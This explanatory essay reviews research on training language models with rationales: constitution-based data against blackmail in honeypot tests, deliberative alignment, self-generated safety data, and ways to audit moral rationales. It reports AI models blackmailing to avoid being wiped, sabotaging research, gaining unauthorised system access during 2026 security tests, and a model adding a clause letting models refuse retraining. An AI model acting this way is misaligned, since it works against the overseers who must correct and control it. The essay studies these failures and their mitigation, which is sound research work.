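| Difficult advice without step 4 | – | 2% |
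| Difficult advice without step 6 | – | 19% |

The advice data contained no scenes of an AI under threat, yet it matched a dataset 28 times as large. The model trained on the advice data also did best in the separate audit. Almost all of the benefit disappeared without the final rewrite of the response, even though the first draft already came from a prompt containing part of the constitution. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, a large model's written critique had made little difference to its revisions.

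Claude Sonnet 4 was both teacher and student, so this was a form of self-training. The teacher misbehaved in 22% of honeypot runs and the student in about 1%, so training removed most of the teacher's errors, which is one of the two kinds of correction. The voting arithmetic cannot explain this, because the constitution added information that the teacher's own behaviour lacked.

### Documents and stories about Claude

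Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents, which resemble the general text used to train a model before it is trained for conversation. They had Claude invent about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and several thousand subtypes. Claude wrote documents about the constitution for each subtype, and another instance revised them. A final scoring step removed documents that did not fit the constitution. Some were neutral or critical in tone, to resemble real discussion.

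The training data also included fictional stories that narrate an AI's decisions and the reasons for them. About 12,000 of these stories showed the AI setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in hard conversations. Many were about ordinary conversations and none was specifically about blackmail, but adding them to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The best mixture of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

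To test whether these gains last, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller model, three of them trained on the constitution documents, and then trained all four with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that started out better behaved stayed ahead throughout the reinforcement learning.

A model that writes such documents can also add its own ideas. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare documents that would make a model accept changes to its values "even in extreme cases". Claude inserted a clause allowing a model to refuse to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, although the same method had worked for other unusual beliefs. This is one user's anecdote, and the clause may not have caused the failure. But the clause sounds reasonable, so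 a reviewer who did not know the original request would probably have approved it.

### Whether the reasons did the work

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. Their results support this as practical advice for developers but provide much less evidence about faithfulness. In the datasets of model responses, the reasons were explanations addressed to the user, and the researchers had switched off the model's extended thinking. They then measured how the trained models behaved and what values they stated, but did not test whether the reasons a model gave had caused its decision.

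The students may have learned the reasons and begun to act on them. The best evidence is the fall from 15% to 3%, because the assistant resisted temptation in both datasets and they differed mainly in its reasoning. Training on advice also changed how the students acted, which suggests that they learned something more general than a list of forbidden acts. After this training, one model facing the wipe listed five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative, and accepted the decision because the company's leaders had approved it.

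Stated reasons might also gain influence during reinforcement learning. *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* discusses the idea that Claude 3 Opus, by explaining its motives in its responses, caused training to reinforce those responses "for the right reasons". If so, training strengthens the motive along with the behaviour. The idea is speculative and began as an attempt to explain one unusual model.

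Training may instead have changed which character the model plays. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour depended on the name. Stories about kind and composed AIs could improve the character without teaching any argument against blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues accept that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked as well as theirs. A model can supply many details of a character by itself. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes how Claude once told employees it would deliver snacks wearing a navy blue blazer.

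Better-written data could also explain part of the result. The final rewrite probably changed the advice itself as well as the reasons for it. The filter on the honeypot transcripts checked only whether the assistant had given in, so its actions could still differ among the transcripts that passed. In the sample written under the instruction about deception, for example, the assistant also planned to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. So the students that did best may have been imitating better conduct.

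The researchers reduced misbehaviour further by placing an instruction to "stop at nothing" in front of well-behaved responses during training. This result is hard to explain by the reasons alone, because the responses gave no better reasons than before. However, the student was trained to behave well despite a stronger push towards bad behaviour.

Changing the facts of the blackmail test would help to separate these explanations. The trained model accepted the wipe because the leadership had approved it. If Kyle were instead acting without permission, a model that acts on its stated reason should alert the management, while a model that has only learned to play a compliant AI might still accept the wipe. A developer could test the effect of better conduct by deleting the reasons from the rewritten responses, keeping the advice, and training another student on the result.

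### What Claude thinks and what the model thinks

After the document training, Kutasov and colleagues asked models about their values in two ways, "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and got different answers. They interpret this gap as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the Claude character. The gap remained after they added good examples of conversations that follow the constitution, and they also found it in Claude Opus 4.5.

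A model could learn the constitution as a set of facts about Claude and cite it fluently, while its verdicts depended on something else. Its rationales would then be sound but unfaithful. Similarly, a new nurse can know what the hospital's handbook says about false records and still judge a colleague by other standards.

The gap is only a warning sign of this, because both answers are statements and neither shows what causes a verdict. A model that gave the same answer to both questions could still decide on other grounds. Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to answer open-ended questions better and to blackmail less, which is some evidence that the training did more than teach recall. But training on more documents may have improved each of these scores separately.

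### How far the improvement reaches

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but these scores are not equally good evidence of how the models behave in other situations. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios resembling the tests, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

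Kutasov and colleagues say their tests cover a limited set of failures and their auditing cannot rule out catastrophic actions in other situations. They ran the experiments mainly on small and medium-sized models, and do not fully understand why the methods work. They also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This less encouraging assessment is compatible with the earlier account, because training on the honeypot scenarios also generalized poorly, and the advice data were an exception that the researchers found after trying many datasets. Lindsey's judgment is general and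 includes no figure, so readers can't tell from it how often such exceptions occur.

Recent incidents also suggest that a model can refuse to blackmail anyone and still talk itself into a different kind of harm. In summer 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests that deliberately ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of which is motivated reasoning. One of the models was Claude Mythos 5, which had probably received the newer training, since Kutasov and colleagues had applied it to every released model from Opus 4.5 onwards.

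It may also become harder to check which reasons a model acts on. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If it can do the same with moral problems, less of the reasoning that produces its verdicts will appear in the text.

### Deliberative alignment

In Constitutional AI, the student never trains on the principles themselves. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI changed this in December 2024 with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall a written safety policy and reason about it before answering.

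The developers start with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. They give it a request together with the relevant policy text, and it writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A reward model that can see the policy filters the results. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the requests, chains of thought and answers. Finally, they train it with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to score the answers.

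In a published example, a user sends an encoded request for untraceable payment methods that would keep the police from finding him. OpenAI's o1 decodes the message, identifies it as a request for help evading the law, considers the policy and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones.

The removed prompt therefore reappears in the rationale. If a hospital's policy had guided the teacher's advice to the nurse, the student's record would show this. This makes the source of the reasons easier to audit, though a model can cite a policy that had no effect on its decision.

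The teacher could read the policy, but the student has to remember it. Answer-conditioned mathematics rationales had the same problem, and the student learned to state answers it had no way of knowing. A policy should cause less trouble because the same few rules recur across thousands of records, so the student can learn them, whereas each answer belongs to one problem.

### Stronger teachers and uneven students

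OpenAI described deliberative alignment as a model learning from its own reasoning. Other developers use the method to train smaller models on a stronger model's reasoning. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested how well this works, pairing seven teacher models (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) with six students (0.5 to 14 billion). The training requests came from *STAR-1* (2025), which turned the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic into policies for eight categories of harm. The teachers' prompt included these policies and an instruction to treat them "as your memory".

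Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training requests, but their students were not reliably safer, even after reinforcement learning. Small teachers had a clearer drawback, as the largest student's score on general tests fell by 48–57% when it learned from the smallest teacher.

The training reduced the success rate of an attack in which another model keeps rewording a harmful request, from 68% to 18% for one student model and from 88% to 68% for another. But the students were inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful request, many of the requests that had drawn an unsafe answer on a single attempt got safe answers more than half the time. Even the unsafe responses tended to contain reasoning in the style the student had learned, so learning to reason about safety did not ensure a safe answer.

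To find out where the unsafe answers came from, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each trained student with the same model before training. For every token of a response, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The average divergence over a response was lower for unsafe answers than for safe ones, and the two models' internal representations of unsafe answers were also more alike.

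The researchers used this to choose among eight sampled responses, picking the one whose internal representation was least like the original model's. This reduced successful attacks by 28–35% across three safety tests, but lowered scores by 7.6% on grade-school mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge. The same selection method barely helped ordinary instruction-tuned models.

They conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the original student and persists beneath the new reasoning. This is plausible, but the evidence is only correlational. Training taught the student to refuse in a distinctive way, so any response that doesn't refuse will tend to look more like the original model, whatever its cause. The loss of general ability fits this reading, because selecting against the original model also discards useful knowledge. For the nurse's case, the finding means a student's bias about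 rank might come from the student itself, even if the teacher has none. Measuring *D* before training would reveal such a bias.

### A student that writes its own safety data

A student model could write its own training text if text from a stronger teacher suits it badly. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this. The developer adds an instruction before each harmful request, telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. The model writes its reasoning and a refusal, and a separate safety model, Llama-Guard-3, removes any unsafe responses. The developer then deletes the instruction and trains the same model on the remaining responses, together with its normal answers to harmless requests.

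The case for using the student's own text is partly mathematical. Let *p* be the student's ordinary distribution of responses to a request, α the share of them that pass the filter, and *p*⁺ the distribution of those that pass. For any other distribution *q* of acceptable responses:

KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = −log α + KL(*q* ‖ *p*⁺)

The left side measures how far *q* departs from what the student would normally write. If a quarter of the student's responses pass, the term −log α is 2 bits, regardless of who writes the training text. The last term is zero only when the training text follows *p*⁺, so the student's own acceptable responses require the smallest change, and a teacher's usually require more. The refusal instruction also adds to the change because it affects which safe responses the student writes. The researchers' proof that it adds less than a teacher would applies only under certain conditions.

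The next table compares ThinkSafe with two methods that use a larger teacher. SafeChain takes its rationales from DeepSeek-R1, which has 685 billion parameters, and STAR-1 uses 1,000 selected examples of reasoning about policies. Each score averages three harmful-response rates and one rate of refusing harmless requests, so lower is better.

| Student | Before training | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
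|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2% | 45.3% | 41.9% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3% | 37.6% | 25.6% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6% | 29.4% | 15.4% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1% | 33.7% | 13.6% | 19.1% |

ThinkSafe had the best score for six of the seven students tested, and the students mostly kept their ability in mathematics and science. The largest teacher made two of the students in the table less safe, which agrees with what Pathmanathan and Huang found. However, the methods differed in training data as well as in teacher. When two small models of similar size wrote safety data for each other, both lost some reasoning ability, one of them by 22.6 points.

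In both studies, Llama-Guard-3 filtered the training data and also judged the harmful-response tests. This makes their safety measurements less reliable, because the student models may partly have learned to produce responses that Llama-Guard-3 labels safe.

ThinkSafe tells the model the verdict in advance and asks for reasoning that leads to it. This approach did serious damage in mathematics, but it probably does less damage here because the reason for refusing is visible in the request, and the student can find it again without the instruction. Like the hints in STaR, the instruction also supplies examples that the model would rarely produce unaided. ThinkSafe also tested a version without the instruction, which sampled five responses per request and kept a request only if all five were safe. A model that responds safely 70% of the time would pass this filter on only 17% of requests (0.7⁵).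 Trained this way, Qwen3-8B ended up slightly worse than before training, at 21.3%.

Lee, Park and colleagues also ran the missing comparison, training on verdicts without reasons. They deleted the reasoning from the refusals but kept it in the answers to harmless requests. The score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B worsened from 19.1% to 33.7%, and that of the 7B version from 29.5% to 44.4%. Qwen3-0.6B improved slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%. So reasons can greatly affect what a student learns, but they do not always help. The researchers suspect that switching between reasoning and not reasoning may have disrupted the students, which would exaggerate the value of the reasons.

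Another baseline trained students to produce the same thought before every refusal. Trained this way, Qwen3-0.6B refused 83.6% of harmless requests that superficially resembled harmful ones, compared with 6.4% under ThinkSafe. Reasoning about the particular request may have helped the student learn when a rule does not apply, although the two methods also differed in their data.

Safety data can be written this way only after someone has sorted the requests into harmful and harmless. In the nurse's case, a developer would have to choose the verdict first, just as STaR relies on an answer key.

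## Checking moral rationales without an answer key

A moral dataset usually has no agreed answer key, so a developer can't check a student model's answers against one as they could in mathematics. The developer has to decide how far the evidence from mathematics and medicine applies to moral rationales, and find other ways to check them.

### What carries over from mathematics and medicine

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, answer-conditioned training did no measured harm on multiple-choice tests. The nurse's verdict is also a choice between short options, so such training might leave moral verdicts as accurate as before. But Jiang and colleagues found that medical explanations got worse while answers improved, and they think the risk arises when a short answer puts few limits on its explanation. The verdict "Report it" may carry that risk, because it puts very few limits on the reasons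 that can accompany it.

These inferences are compatible, because multiple-choice scores are evidence about verdicts and the medical audit is evidence about reasons.

The inference about verdicts is the weaker of the two, since a more direct comparison had the opposite result. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, to judge whether material is harmful. On one test, the model scored 88.4 after training on labels alone and 78.4 after training on labels with generated rationales. On another, the scores were 78.0 and 38.3, where random guessing would score 50. The experiment did not vary whether the writer of the rationales had seen the label, so it can't show that answer-conditioning caused the lower scores. It does show that training on rationales can make a student worse even when the verdict is short.

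The inference about reasons is stronger, but it covers only part of a moral rationale. An expert could check the factual claim that the next shift will rely on the record, as Jiang and colleagues' experts checked medical claims, but nobody can look up whether the risk to a patient outweighs a colleague's trust. In medicine, errors rose most sharply in steps that proposed or weighed possible diagnoses, from 31.1% to 61.8%, although the judge model could see the correct answer, which may have exaggerated the peak. Moral rationales consist largely of weighing, which is the hardest part to check and may also be the most prone to error.

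A cautious tone is not much help either. The medical student hedged about as often after training as before, though it made many more errors. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) reports a student that corrected itself 0.83 times per response, compared with 0.28 for its teacher. Filtering the training data reduced the student's rate to 0.15. The researchers think the unfiltered rationales contained traces of the diagnosis shown to the teacher, in phrases like "wait—the ground truth says X". A student trained on moral rationales may likewise keep reconsidering because it is imitating a teacher that struggled to justify an assigned verdict.

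### Asking people

Human judgment is the obvious substitute for a key. Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, used it to build a dataset about how circumstances change the morality of an action. For example, setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable as revenge. They worked in four steps:

1. They gave GPT-3 an action and asked for a situation that made it more ethical, or less ethical, with a reason. The model therefore wrote every rationale for an assigned direction.
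2. Crowdworkers labelled about 20,000 of the situations, and the researchers trained a critic model to predict whether people would accept that a situation had the assigned effect.
3. They trained a student with three billion parameters on the 85,000 examples that the critic passed.
4. The student wrote new examples, the critic and a filter for repetition removed some, and the researchers trained the student again. They did this twice before training a final student on 578,000 examples.

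| Model | Situations the critic passed | Situations people judged valid | Rationales people judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (teacher) | 53% | 56% | 93% |
| First student | 68% | 54% | 91% |
| After one round of self-training | 75% | 60% | 93% |
| After two rounds | 79% | 62% | 93% |
| Final student | 86% | 71% | 92% |

The critic's pass rate rose by 33 points from teacher to final student, but the human rating rose by only 15. A developer who relied on the critic alone would have thought the improvement was more than twice as large as it was. For the first student, the critic's pass rate rose by 15 points while the human rating fell by two. The same critic selected the training data and graded the results, so the students were partly learning what the critic would accept.

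The rationales hardly changed, which is unsurprising because the critic's input included only the action, the direction and the situation, not the rationale. Rao and colleagues concentrated on the situations because they had found that more than 90% of rationales were good when the situation was good.

Repeated self-training did not make the rationales worse, which is mildly reassuring. However, the annotators judged only whether a rationale explained how the situation had its assigned effect. A rationale for "say nothing" could pass by explaining that silence protects a frightened colleague, even if it also contained a false claim about the missed dose. The 92% therefore mainly measures how well the student's rationales support the side it was assigned.

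People also disagreed about the moral question itself. All three annotators gave the same answer for over 90% of rationales but only 57% of situations. The critic was 86% accurate, but the researchers tested it only on cases where the annotators were unanimous, so that accuracy may not hold for a contested case like the nurse's.

Experts can instead list in advance what a good analysis should contain. For MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark, philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each dilemma, and a judge model checks responses against them. The benchmark's own rule is that criteria should fit most good answers instead of one line of argument. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had two models find and rewrite the criteria that broke this rule, 44% of the total. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3, so much of the apparent weakness in the models' reasoning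 may have come from the wording of the criteria.

With the new criteria, the small model Qwen 3.5 9B scored 89.5 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. A filter that nearly every response passes cannot remove many bad rationales. Such criteria also check only what a response includes. If the nurse's criteria required a mention of the next shift, a teacher that spared surgeons could satisfy them every time. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their results do not establish whether models judge for the right reasons.

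### Choosing a theory

A developer can also pick an ethical theory and treat its verdicts as correct. For *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) took 680 scenarios on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions. They used a pre-hoc approach, in which Claude Sonnet 4 received a theory, reasoned from it and then selected an action, rather than a post-hoc approach, in which a model would receive an action and name the theory that best justified it. Because Claude Sonnet 4 had no assigned action to defend, the pre-hoc approach avoids the main fault of answer-conditioned rationales. But the accuracy of the resulting answer key depends on how well Claude Sonnet 4 applies each theory.

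They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by reinforcement learning, with a separate run for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics (acting as a person of good character would). They trained on 119 of the scenarios where the theories disagreed and tested on another 50. The model earned 3 points for choosing the theory's action, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each of the theory's keywords in its reasoning, up to 2 points.

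Because of this cap, a response that chooses the wrong action but uses every keyword scores 1 point, while one that chooses the right action and uses none scores 3. But two responses that choose the right action can still score 3 and 5 points when only their vocabulary differs. A model could learn to mention "duty" in its advice to the nurse even if duty had no influence on the advice.

To measure the result, An and Du first calculated *s*, the share of a theory's preferred actions that the model chose in the test scenarios. They then converted the three values into scores that add up to 1, using a temperature τ:

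score for theory *f* = exp(*s*_f / τ) / sum over the three theories of exp(*s* / τ)

Training raised the utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue ethics score started at 0.586 and only fell from there. These are the best scores at any point in training, which makes them optimistic, and the formula also magnifies differences. If τ were 0.1, a model that chose 70% of the utilitarian actions and 40% of the actions for each of the other theories would score 0.91 for utilitarianism. So training changed the model's choices in new cases, but by less than the scores suggest. The experiment did not test whether the written reasoning caused those choices.

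Using one theory as the answer key may also move a model away from ordinary moral judgment. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, gave six models 100 scenarios from standard moral benchmarks. The models matched the benchmarks' answers 60.8% of the time when they reasoned in steps and could draw on any theory, and 53.4% when the prompt restricted them to one. Training a model on a single theory might have a different effect from prompting it to use one.

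### Borrowing a character's values

In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing a moral theory by pairing each dilemma with a character whose stated values determine the answer. In one example, an ethics commission has reprimanded a fire chief for taking wood from trees that his firefighters cut down. The character paired with this dilemma cares about ethical conduct in public service but also believes in forgiving honest mistakes. A model asked whether punishing the chief is acceptable from this character's perspective should answer "ambiguous".

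Their training method, MET-D, is a form of self-training. The model receives a list of 37 "grounds", which are theories and principles from philosophy and psychology. It selects those that seem relevant and reasons from them to "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", without being given the right answer. The researchers then train the model on the rationales that end in the right answer. Because there are three possible answers, a random guess passes this filter one time in three, compared with one time in two if the only answers were "yes" and "no".

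Training raised Qwen3-4B's score on a test in six languages from 58.8 to 62.8. About two thirds of this gain remained when the researchers left the grounds out of the trained model's prompt, so most of it did not depend on having them listed. In 20 English examples, the share of selected grounds that the model used in its reasoning rose from 52% to 61%. In the fire chief's case, the untrained model selected ten grounds, mentioned two, and answered "yes".

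Lee, Kwon and colleagues point out that using a ground is different from weighing it against others. Some of the trained model's rationales mentioned more grounds without weighing them.

In the nurse example, a developer could specify a character who puts patients before colleagues. The correct verdict would then be the same for a junior colleague and a surgeon, so the filter would reject rationales for sparing surgeons. This is an advantage over asking people to approve rationales one at a time. But the answer key only tests whether the model applied the character's values, and someone still has to decide whether the nurse should share them.

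### Principled language in 13 models

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) give a reason not to trust a rationale just because it sounds principled. They presented six classic dilemmas to 13 models, using three kinds of prompt, and had a judge model assign each of more than 600 responses to one of Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The lowest stages involve punishment and self-interest, the middle stages involve social expectations and rules, and the highest involve abstract principles such as universal rights.

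The judge placed 86% of the responses in the top two stages, where only about 20% of people's reasoning typically falls. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 to 5.61, and the kind of prompt made no significant difference. Most models made choices that broadly matched their reasons, but some (most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B) gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. Kasat and colleagues call this mismatch moral decoupling. They suggest that alignment training, which trains models to give responses that people approve of, teaches them the language of mature moral reasoning separately from the decision.

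The finding about language is more secure than the finding about decoupling. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and a person can defend either side of a dilemma at any stage, so it is unclear how a choice can belong to a stage. The top stages also resemble what alignment training rewards, and the researchers acknowledge that this could make their interpretation circular.

A constant stage also doesn't mean that the reasoning is always the same, although the researchers suggest it does. An argument about property and an argument about honesty can both count as stage 5. Huang and colleagues found that the leading ethical theory changed from one reasoning step to the next 55% to 58% of the time, although one step in their prompt asked for multiple perspectives.

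The scores also depend entirely on judge models. Three judges gave similar averages, but they may all give higher scores to the same kind of language, and the study included no human labels to check them against. A judge model's ratings can differ greatly from people's. In Huang and colleagues' work, a judge rated how justified the shifts between theories were, and its average score was about 0.19 out of 1, while human annotators accepted 94.4% of the shifts they read.

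Another weakness is that the dilemmas include well-known ones, such as the trolley problem and Kohlberg's story of Heinz, who considers stealing a drug for his dying wife. The models' training data probably includes many discussions of both, and the models might reason differently about a less familiar case, such as a falsified medication record. Finally, Kasat and colleagues accept that they cannot show that alignment training caused the pattern, because they compared finished models that differ in many ways instead of training otherwise identical models with and without alignment.

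Even with these limits, the study suggests that a filter for principled language would let nearly every rationale through. A developer will learn more by changing a detail of the case and checking whether the verdict and the reasons change.

### A proposed audit

The audit proposed below combines tests that researchers have used separately, often outside ethics, and applies them to a dataset of cases like the nurse's.

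The developer gives the teacher model each situation without a verdict and samples ten responses. The prompt asks for reasons before a verdict because Samway and colleagues found that models' reasons shift when they explain a choice afterwards. If the dataset's verdict is "say nothing" but the teacher advises reporting in nine of the ten responses, the existing rationale probably defends a position that the teacher would not normally take.

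The developer can also compare how early the new and existing rationales state a verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) provides a prompt for a judge model, which skips any summary of the story, divides the remaining analysis into thirds, and checks whether a verdict appears in the first third, before any discussion of the other side. Rhetorical questions that presuppose blame also count as verdicts. An early verdict may be reasonable in an easy case, so both sets should cover the same cases.

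A developer can check the teacher's rationales by swapping the verdict. In a case about a missed dose in a hospital, the developer tells the teacher that the correct verdict is "report it", then that it is "say nothing", and collects a rationale for each. When Ma and colleagues planted wrong answers to science questions, their teacher argued for them about 60% of the time. Arguing both sides of an ethical question is not a fault in itself, so the developer should compare the facts in the two rationales. If the missed dose is dangerous in one and harmless in the other, the teacher is fitting the facts to the verdict. Someone who knows hospitals can count these contradictions.

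The developer swaps the colleague's rank and measures the gap *D* in how often the teacher advises reporting. If the teacher advises it in about 75% of cases, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 12 points with 100 pairs, but only about 5 points with 600. Other pairs can vary the colleague's sex or the order of the options.

Some pairs should differ in a detail that does matter, such as whether someone has already corrected the record. Otherwise, a teacher whose advice never changes would score perfectly for ignoring rank, even though it might be ignoring the whole case. Kasat and colleagues also suggest dilemmas in which the noblest-sounding response is the wrong one. In the nurse's case, the colleague could appeal to dignity and forgiveness while a patient is still at risk.

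The developer should decide which details are irrelevant before seeing any results. Even a person's rank might matter, for example if a surgeon could punish a nurse for reporting.

**Compare students.** The developer trains three copies of one model on the same situations and verdicts:

| Student | What accompanies each verdict in training |
|---|---|
| Verdict-only | Nothing |
| Answer-blind | The rationale that the teacher wrote before reaching the verdict |
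| Assigned-verdict | A new rationale that the teacher wrote after being told to justify the same verdict |

Because the verdicts are identical in all three training sets, any gap in how they treat junior and senior colleagues is the same too. The developer then repeats the rank test on each student and on the original model, and asks people to count false claims without knowing which student wrote them. Each student needs several training runs because results can vary widely between runs.

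| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| *D* rises equally in all three students, and no rationale mentions rank | The verdicts pass on the bias, and the rationales hide it |
| *D* is larger in the students trained on rationales than in the verdict-only student | The rationales strengthen the dependence on rank |
| *D* is smaller in the students trained on rationales, and their advice changes when someone has corrected the record | These students have begun to act on the risk to the patient |
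| The assigned-verdict student makes more false claims than the answer-blind student | Justifying assigned verdicts made the teacher's rationales worse training material |

The comparison takes nine training runs, three for each of the three students. The other tests require no training, so a developer can do them first and repair the dataset if the teacher changes its facts to suit the verdict or its advice to suit the colleague's rank.
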